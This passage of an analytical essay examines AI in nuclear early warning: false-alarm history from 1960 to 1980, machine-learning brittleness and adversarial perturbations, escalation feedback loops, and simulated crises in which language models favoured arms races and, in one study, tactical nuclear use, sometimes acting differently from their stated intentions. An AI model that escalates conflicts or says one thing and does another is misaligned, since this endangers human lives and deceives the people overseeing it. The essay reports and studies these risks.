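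This result depends almost entirely on the detectors' false alarms being independent. Suppose a tenth of each detector's false alarms have a cause that sets off both, such as a fault in a computer they share. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. About 10,000 false alarms would then set off both detectors, and the chance of attack given two alarms would be only about 9 per cent. Adding more detectors with the same weakness would not help, because the shared fault would set them off too. For the chance to be 90 per cent, no more than about one false alarm in 1,000 could have a shared cause.

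### Confirmation by different sensors

This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking infrared satellites against radar. Two satellites of the same type would be a weaker check, since the same sunlit cloud could fool both. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), called dual phenomenology a fundamental design feature of the warning system.

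The data also need separate routes to the people who judge them. In 1980 the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their duty officers could compare two computations of the same data. The remaining sensors reported only to NORAD.

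A single AI model that reads every sensor could undo much of this. The satellite and the radar would still rely on different physics, but their data would pass through the same software. If officers saw only the merged result, they would in effect have one detector. It might be a very good one, because comparing sensors would eliminate many false alarms that affect only one of them. Most of the remaining errors would affect everything at once, from causes such as corrupted input, a software fault or training data from a single flawed simulator. A second model trained on the same data would be a poor check on the first.

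*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine learning filter that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. A filter on one sensor leaves the others independent, so it is less dangerous than software that merges all the data before anyone has looked at them separately.

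### How a crisis changes the calculation

The estimated chance of an attack before an alarm is taken into account, which statisticians call the prior, varies. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one. The same alarm should therefore be more likely to signal a real attack during a war than in peacetime. The table repeats the illustrative example with different priors.

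| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After two alarms with independent errors | After two alarms if a tenth of false alarms are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | over 99.9% | 99% |

If a crisis makes an attack a thousand times more likely, an officer is right to treat a single alarm as probably genuine. But an officer who is merely nervous, when the chance of attack has barely changed, may use the same reasoning to treat an alarm with about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine as almost certain. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as forces move and an enemy interferes with sensors. If they became ten times as common, the 91 per cent in the last row would fall to about 50 per cent.

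Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack. A White House memorandum from January 1978, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, cited the "vast experience" gained from recording launches almost every day as evidence that the sensors were reliable. There is no comparable experience of attacks. About 24,000 days have passed without one since the first American missile-warning radar began work in October 1960. That record is consistent with a daily chance of one in a million, but also with one in 25,000, which would produce a quiet run of this length about 38 per cent of the time. After one alarm, the chance that an attack is real would be 1 per cent using the first figure and 28 per cent using the second. Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every day, which is certainly false.

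Any software that reports a probability of attack therefore contains somebody's guess about the prior, sometimes by accident. A developer who trains a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet days has built in a prior of one-half. Given the single alarm from the example, a model that had learned those data perfectly would report a 99.99 per cent chance of attack, when the right answer is 1 per cent. Developers can correct for this, but only by choosing another prior. If the model's inputs include political tension, a president who also allows for it will count it twice.

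### False alarms and missed attacks

Satellites identify launches by comparing infrared signals with those of earlier missiles. Hart and Goldwater called detecting every launch without flooding officers with irrelevant detections "a continuing problem". In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences on events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and 78 on possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69.

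They went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, only four times in those eighteen months, or about once every 137 days. They had never convened a missile attack conference. If the chance of attack on any given day were one in a million, learning that a threat assessment conference had begun would imply about a 1 in 7,000 chance of attack.

Two of the four alarms did not come from faulty computers. On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), by William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles launched from near the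 Kuril Islands in a training exercise, so even a perfect launch detector would have raised this alarm. The predicted track of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended five minutes later, when officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980).

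The number of false alarms also depends on which events are counted. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had assessed his confidence in the warning as "no" each time. That total probably excludes most of the events that led to lower-level conferences.

The evidence officers should demand depends on what they will do next. Acting makes sense when the odds of attack are greater than the harm of acting needlessly divided by the harm of failing to act in a real attack. A false alarm that starts bombers' engines wastes only some fuel and sleep, so a 1 per cent chance of attack is reason enough to start them. Launching missiles on the same evidence would start a nuclear war by mistake 99 times out of 100.

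Some Chinese analysts worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, according to Lora Saalman's 2018 article *Fear of false negatives*. China long kept a small nuclear force and planned to retaliate only after absorbing a strike. A false alarm would therefore trigger little response, while an undetected strike by stealthy or hypersonic weapons could destroy much of the force. Analysts with this worry might accept more false alarms in return for software that detects faint signals. The argument weakens if China moves towards launching on warning, because false alarms then become much more dangerous.

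### The moon over Greenland, 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a set of large radars for detecting Soviet missiles approaching over the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, had been in initial operation for less than a week when, on 5 October 1960, its radar picked up echoes from the moon and the site reported a possible missile threat.

Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues record in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the warning as false. Engineers later improved the filtering so that the moon would not cause another false alarm. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, a spending limit had left Thule with four search radars and no tracking radar, although one purpose of the tracking radar was to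 reduce false alarms. Builders started on one in the same month as the alarm and finished it in July 1961.

Popular versions are more dramatic. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on runways across the continent. Wainstein and colleagues mention neither detail. They wrote fifteen years later under a Pentagon contract, but their study was top secret, so they had little reason to reassure the public. If a display did show 99.9 per cent, the figure probably described how closely the echoes matched a missile raid. If the prior probability of an attack in a given period is one in a million, and a detector raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods, an alarm means there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance of attack.

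### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum held in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's command centre convened a threat assessment conference.

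Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The radars were working normally and had detected no missiles, and the satellites showed no launches. Brown wrote that officers judged the threat false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown added that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

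Brzezinski's experience was more alarming, if Robert Gates's later memoir is right. In Gates's account, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Odom woke Brzezinski with news of 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he learned from a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. He was relying on a processed count passed on by telephone, while the officers who could see the sensors had doubts almost at once.

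Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, since software for simulating an attack was already running in a test on NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Brzezinski's deputy on Carter's staff complained that it was impossible to tell from Brown's memorandum what had happened. Programmers had written this software line by line, so even readable code does not guarantee an explanation after a failure.

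Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days (Joint Chiefs of Staff, *NORAD False Events*, 1980). The causes differed from those in November, and officers recognised both errors quickly.

### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

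At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the same display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, but within two minutes SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. It took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles too. The duty officer eventually convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first display.

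Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screens never showed the false missiles because its data took another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

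On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles returned. A software change failed to stop them. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time officers did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. It later added checks on outgoing messages and removed the missile counts from the test messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version before alerting crews.

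Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials might have launched bombers or done something worse if there had been a Soviet missile test at the same moment or a serious political crisis. This fits the arithmetic, because a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack and a coincidental launch removes the strongest evidence against the alarm. Brown worried instead that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The senators also asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of erroneous data.

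### Would AI have mistaken the 1979 test for an attack?

Lin argues that an AI system integrating all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have interpreted the 1979 incident as a real attack. He reasons that a realistic training tape contains all the sensor data an actual attack would produce, so only a decision-maker able to look beyond those data could recognise the mistake.

Brown's memorandum does not support this for 1979. The false attack appeared on NORAD's display, but the satellites and radars kept working and detected nothing. A model connected directly to them would have received the same data as on an ordinary day. Lin would probably have been right about a model that received only the output of NORAD's computer, because it would have had no evidence against an attack. The output of a model with both inputs would have depended on how it handled contradictions between them.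 If all sources agreed in every attack used for training, its developers could not have known in advance what it would do.

Lin's argument works better when false data enter through the sensor network itself. This happened on 6 March 1980, when a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test and simulated data went out as real. Officers recognised the error from information that did not come from sensors. They had known about the test for 72 hours, warning lights indicated a test, and an open voice line connected the command posts.

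Developers could supply some of it to an AI system, for example by giving it the test schedule and labelling all data with the machine that produced them. Suppose, again for illustration, that during a test there is a one in ten chance that simulated data will leak into the live system. The likelihood ratio of an alarm then falls from 9,900 to about 10, and the chance of attack after it is only about 1 in 100,000. However, software that discounts alarms this heavily during tests could also dismiss a real attack that coincided with one. A call to the radar crew would be a better check, if there were time.

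Political and military context also matters, and Agahi notes that AI systems may lack it. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used such context in 1983, when he doubted a satellite alarm partly because it showed so few missiles. But people can also struggle to recognize a false alarm. In 1979, NORAD's staff could not at first tell the simulated attack from a real one, and they needed evidence from outside the faulty display to expose the error.

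## Why models and the systems around them behave unexpectedly

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip. A trained model can give a badly wrong answer even when every chip works, because nobody decided what it should do in situations that the training data don't cover. Connecting several models, or using them against an adversary whose own systems react, adds more behaviour that nobody decided on.

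### Between and beyond the examples

Training fits a mathematical function to examples. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this for military readers with a curve fitted through eleven points that lie close to a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together but drifts away from it across a wide gap. A more flexible function, such as a large neural network, could swing wildly inside the gap.

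Four points are enough to show why. Take the true rule y = x², with examples at x = 0, 1, 2 and 10. The formula

y = x² + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 10)

gives the right answer for all four examples whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each of them. Everywhere else, c matters.

| Input x | True value | Formula with c = 0.1 | Formula with c = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (close to examples) | 2.25 | 2.57 | 1.93 |
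| 6 (in the gap) | 36 | −12 | 84 |
| 12 (beyond the examples) | 144 | 408 | −120 |

The four examples cannot show which value of c is right. Real training methods tend to favour smoother functions, which is one reason models often do well on new inputs, but the true rule may not be smooth. An image has a million or more input values instead of one, so most possible images are far from every training example.

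Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on examples held back from the same collection as its training data. Most of these are close to the training examples, where the model fits well, so a high score is weak evidence of how it will perform on cases the training data doesn't cover.

Small error rates also add up. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection model that is right about 95 per cent of the time on a single piece of an image. Some items take 30 pieces to inspect. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5 per cent. Under the same assumption, software that classified 30 incoming tracks with the same accuracy would get all of them right only about one time in five.

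### Small changes that flip an answer

Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier fail. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual example, in which a classifier gives the wrong answer for a photograph of a panda after changes too slight for a person to see.

An influential explanation from 2014 is that networks respond almost linearly to their many inputs, so tiny effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds the results, and a positive total indicates a launch. If every pixel shifts by a thousandth of the brightness range, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001, which is 10. That could raise the model's estimated probability of a launch from 0.7 per cent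 to 99.3 per cent. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by only about 0.01. A developer who tests a model only with random noise may therefore wrongly conclude that it is very stable.

Accidental noise is unlikely to change a model's answer unless the input was already close to the borderline between two answers. Deliberate deception is a larger worry. An adversary would have to influence what a distant sensor records, which is much harder than editing an image file, and would probably not know the details of the model. But keeping those details secret is only a partial defence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that inputs made to fool one network often fool others with a different design and training data. A backup model from another supplier might therefore fail on the same input.

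*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Defense Department's AI office, calls AI algorithms "often surprisingly brittle" and says that usually no formal theory guarantees how a model will behave.

A model can also fail to react to a small change that matters. Stadelmann and colleagues quote a language model's reply to an altered version of a well-known riddle, in which a surgeon "who is the boy's father" says he cannot operate on his son. Asked who the surgeon is, the model replied that she is the boy's mother, which is the answer to the original riddle. A model could make the same kind of mistake in a crisis that resembled a famous one in all but one important detail.

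### High confidence in wrong answers

A model's confidence often does not fall when the model is likely to be wrong, which makes many errors harder for officers to work around. A classifier typically computes a score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two categories, a lead of 1 point gives the top category 73 per cent, and a lead of 10 points gives it 99.995 per cent. The percentage depends only on the lead, so it can be high even when the input is far from the training data.

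Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network can give highly confident predictions for inputs very unlike those it was trained on. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a straight-line formula in each. The outermost regions extend to infinity, so as an input moves outward in almost any direction, one category's score pulls further ahead of the others and confidence approaches 100 per cent.

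The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It is more relevant to software that takes in numbers such as a calculated speed or altitude, since a fault could produce values far outside the normal range. Hein and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Training networks to give low confidence on artificial noise images also greatly reduced their confidence on several kinds of unfamiliar images.

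The evidence for satellite and aerial images is more direct. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on civilian tasks such as identifying land use, then added simulated cloud and other disturbances. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 per cent, yet the models remained overconfident. A rule that discarded low-confidence answers would have kept nearly all the wrong answers.

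Training models on satellite images did not make their confidence more reliable under cloud. On two sets of colour satellite images, specialised models and models trained on everyday photographs were equally well calibrated in clear conditions, with an average gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Under fairly heavy simulated cloud, the gap grew to 25 points for the general models and 44 for the specialised ones. Of the standard corrections the researchers tried, averaging several models did not solve the problem, and another method roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

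The labels for these models concerned land, whereas a missile-warning model has to detect rocket plumes. A plume is a simpler target, and a warning satellite records a sequence of images instead of a single one. Still, given these results, it is hard to assume that officers could tell from a confidence figure when conditions have deteriorated.

### Updates that break what used to work

Developers will want to update a model when a new missile appears or they discover an error. In rule-based software, a programmer can often change one rule and leave the others alone, although even that can have side effects. Retraining a model adjusts many parameters together, and each affects many answers. The updated model can therefore be more accurate on average but wrong in cases that the old version got right.

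*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures how many problems small, downloadable language models stop solving after an update. On one programming test, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, depending on the model, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of those. In one example, the old model correctly calculated how many collisions occur when two groups of n cars drive through each other (n × n), and the new one gave a wrong formula.

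They also looked for a warning sign that could identify the newly broken answers when the correct ones are unknown. Some signs worked for some tasks, but none was best across all models and tasks. The study did not cover larger models, which may break fewer answers.

Image classifiers have the same problem. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), such failures are most likely when developers add new categories, as they would when adding a new type of missile to a warning model. Repeating all the old tests would catch failures on the tested cases, but not on untested inputs where officers had come to rely on the old version.

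### Perrow's normal accidents

Engineers might understand every component of a system and still not understand how the components behave together. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong, and the operators could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

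The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes the two parts of Perrow's theory, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that components can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily understand. Typical signs are feedback loops, shared connections and indirect information about what is happening. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack, a fixed order of steps and no chance to pause the process to think.

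A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a substitute can take over a class and a dean can reverse a decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that everyone understands what has happened if it fails. Perrow thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that no safeguard prevents. He called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the structure of the system, although they may be very rare. Where the possible damage is catastrophic, he recommended abandoning the system, scaling it back or redesigning it.

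The American nuclear command network has many opportunities for unplanned interactions because its roughly 250 systems form about 31,000 possible pairs. Most of these pairs probably never exchange data, but designers have to know which ones do and under what conditions.

Perrow also identified a dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control because there is no time for local discussion, but complexity calls for local control because only people close to the equipment can understand a strange combination of small faults. The American nuclear chain needs both. Only the president can order a launch, but in 1979 and 1980 duty officers with direct sensor data realised that the attack warnings were false.

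### Sagan and the high-reliability reply

Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the American nuclear forces in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. A 1995 conference summary of his argument, also titled *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why accidents remain possible. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures. Tight coupling lets one failure lead quickly to others. The organisations' own interests limit what they learn from near misses.

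Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts how a safety measure at the Thule radar station created a danger of its own. The United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near the station so that, if communications failed, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In January 1968 that bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that the conventional explosives in its four nuclear bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. If the bomber had hit the station, the United States would have lost both the radar and its backup at once, much as it would in the opening minutes of an attack. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air that year.

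The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit the theory fairly well. The test messages that the faulty chip corrupted were themselves a safety measure, and the rules adopted after the 1979 error did not prevent a similar error months later.

Another group of researchers reached more hopeful conclusions by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, including air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers. They credited constant training, backup systems, learning from mistakes, leaders who put safety first, and giving people at lower levels the authority to act. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. One of them, Karlene Roberts, suggested counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands.

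Routine missile warning does well by that test. At the rate of 1979 and early 1980, NORAD's officers would have held about 25,000 routine conferences in ten years. But nearly all of this practice was with harmless launches in peacetime, and very little was with false alarms during a severe crisis.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. They argue that the high-reliability cases are loosely coupled, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone a landing. The record is worse in combat. In 1988, for example, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The high-reliability studies therefore offer little guidance for systems whose operators cannot delay a decision.

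Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only safety measure he seriously considers is adding backups. Engineers can instead remove hazards, simplify the design or separate its components. They can also limit the damage without predicting the cause, just as lifeboats help whatever causes a ship to sink. This is a good answer for many industries but less reassuring for nuclear war, which has no equivalent of a lifeboat. It does mean, though, that the risk of an accident depends on design choices.

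Past close calls don't settle the argument, because the same incident can show that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky. Sagan, quoted by the Hudson Institute, called this the "catch 22 of close calls". The theory allows for long runs of luck. *Accidents, Normal* cites an official count of 17 chemical releases in the United States over twenty years that could each have been as deadly as the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, which killed thousands. None was as deadly, because the other necessary conditions were missing. For a false nuclear alarm, one such condition might be a political crisis.

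### Does AI add complexity or remove it?

It could do either, depending on where it is installed. The table applies four of Perrow's warning signs to uses of AI in nuclear command. Nobody has published measurements of these effects in a nuclear system.

| Warning sign | How AI could make it worse | How AI could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared connections | One model processes the data from every sensor | Separate models each filter a single sensor |
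| Limited understanding | Officers cannot trace the reasons for an output | Software points out when command posts have different data |
| No slack | Software passes alerts on before anyone has checked them | Faster processing leaves officers more minutes for checking |
| Only one way to proceed | Staff get out of practice at working without the model | Software finds new routes for messages when links fail |

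Most of the helpful uses are narrow tools that leave the rest of the chain unchanged, while most of the harmful ones merge things that used to be separate. The largest promised gains in speed also come from this merging.

In his article for the Arms Control Association, Lieutenant General Shanahan expects errors to spread once several models use each other's outputs, so that a minor mistake in one could have disproportionate effects elsewhere. He also points out that no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that past safety reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that both assumptions may fail for AI.

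Divided responsibility makes unexpected behavior harder to catch. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a robot that undergoes two separate reviews. A cybersecurity team looks for ordinary software weaknesses, and a safety board checks the mechanical parts. Neither considers that a manipulated image could make the robot move dangerously, so both approve it.

### When two sides' systems react to each other

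Neither country can review the other's software. Each side watches the other's forces and may raise its own alert level in response to what it detects. A toy model shows what can happen as a result.

Let A and B be two adversaries, and suppose that each raises its alert by a fixed fraction f of any rise it detects on the other side. A's alert goes up by 1 because of a false alarm. B responds with f, A responds to that with f², B with f³, and so on. The total rise on A's side is

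1 + f² + f⁴ + f⁶ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f²), provided that f is less than 1.

B's total is f times as large.

| Fraction f | Final rise for A | Final rise for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 1.1 | no limit | no limit |

A small change from 0.9 to 1.1 determines whether the crisis levels off. At 0.9, each side responds with slightly less than it detected, and the crisis levels off at about five times the original disturbance. At 1.1, each side responds with slightly more than it detected, and the rise never stops, with A's alert up by 34 after ten responses from each side.

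Testing either system alone would not reveal the problem, because a recording does not react to the system's response and so there is no loop. Engineers would replay a recorded rise of 1 and get a response of 0.9 or 1.1, either of which seems proportionate. If the two sides have different fractions, the outcome depends on their product. A country with a restrained fraction of 0.8 is safe against an opponent with 1.2, since the product is 0.96, but not against one with 1.3, which gives 1.04. It cannot calculate this without knowing the opponent's fraction, which the opponent will almost certainly keep secret.

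Speed also matters because faster responses leave leaders far less time to notice the pattern and interrupt it, even though the mathematics is the same. Twenty responses take five days if each needs six hours of staff work, but only three hours and twenty minutes if software reduces this to ten minutes.

Unlike in the formula, real alert levels rise in a few fixed steps up to a maximum, and leaders can refuse to respond. During the Able Archer exercise in 1983, Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, advised against raising the alert of US forces when Soviet forces raised theirs. In the model, this corresponds to an American fraction of zero, which ends the exchange immediately. A program that recommended matching every Soviet step would have recommended raising the US alert.

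Forces that can survive an attack make such restraint easier. In a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that if an enemy knows we can wait and check an ambiguous warning, it can wait too and be "less jumpy".

### The flash crash of 2010

Nobody has documented a loop like this between nuclear warning systems, but one has occurred in finance. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the two regulators that investigated, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

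At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time a large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the overall level of the stock market. The investor's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume although few new buyers had appeared. The higher volume made the program sell faster, as The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains.

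By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The contract's price stabilised when trading resumed, but some individual shares kept falling for a while. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

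In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed the futures trades account by account and found that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Their programs apparently ran as they did on any other day, and the result was different because the market around them was different. How much blame the traders deserve is debatable. A 2014 version of the study concluded that they did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

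Nuclear forces differ from automated markets in several ways, some of them reassuring. Trading programs act without human approval, while officers and political leaders still decide whether a warning leads to a nuclear response. Even a fast exchange of alerts would take minutes or hours, whereas programs can trade in milliseconds.

Other differences make the nuclear case worse. Buyers and sellers used an exchange that could halt them all at once, and CME Group (2010), which runs it, credits the pause with giving traders time to return. No authority can halt two nuclear powers this way. Exchanges could also cancel many of the worst trades afterwards, and regulators could reconstruct the sequence because they had everyone's records, whereas rival governments would each have only their own. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose buying helps to end a crash, but no government gains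 by lowering its alert level because an enemy has raised its own.

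## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

No government has published a test of a language model inside its nuclear command system, so the evidence on what such a model might advise comes from simulated crises. Reports on these experiments often fail to separate three findings: models tend to escalate, their answers change when someone repeats or rewords the question, and they make different choices from people. The changing answers matter most for predictability, because officers could learn to correct for a model that always recommended slightly too much force.

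### How a model picks each word

A language model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next in its reply and, like a classifier with its categories, turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a word = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all possible words

T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word.

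Suppose a model advising on an ambiguous warning is about to name an action. For simplicity, the next word can only be "wait", which has a score of 2, "disperse", which has 1, or "strike", which has 0.

| Temperature | "wait" | "disperse" | "strike" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

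At a temperature of 1, "wait" is the most likely answer, but if five officers ask the same question separately, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least one of them gets "strike". Differences can also build up within a reply, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. A reply that begins with "The attack" will probably continue differently from one that begins with "The alarm".

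A low temperature makes repeated answers more alike but not better. If "strike" had the top score of 2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would raise its probability from 66.5 per cent to almost 100. Even at a low temperature, rewording the question changes the scores and may change the top answer.

### Escalation in the experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries in an invented world for 14 days. The countries chose from 27 actions, each scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). The world began in calm, with an invasion or with a cyberattack, and Rivera's team ran each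 simulation ten times.

All five models escalated in hard-to-predict patterns and tended to start arms races. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only one whose developer had not trained it further on human ratings of its answers. But nuclear strikes were rare, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

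They were much more common in a later experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and each had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side whose action had the higher value gained territory. Actions at nuclear levels also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps.

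| Model | Games at 450 or above (tactical nuclear use) | Games at 850 or above (strategic threats) | Games at 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
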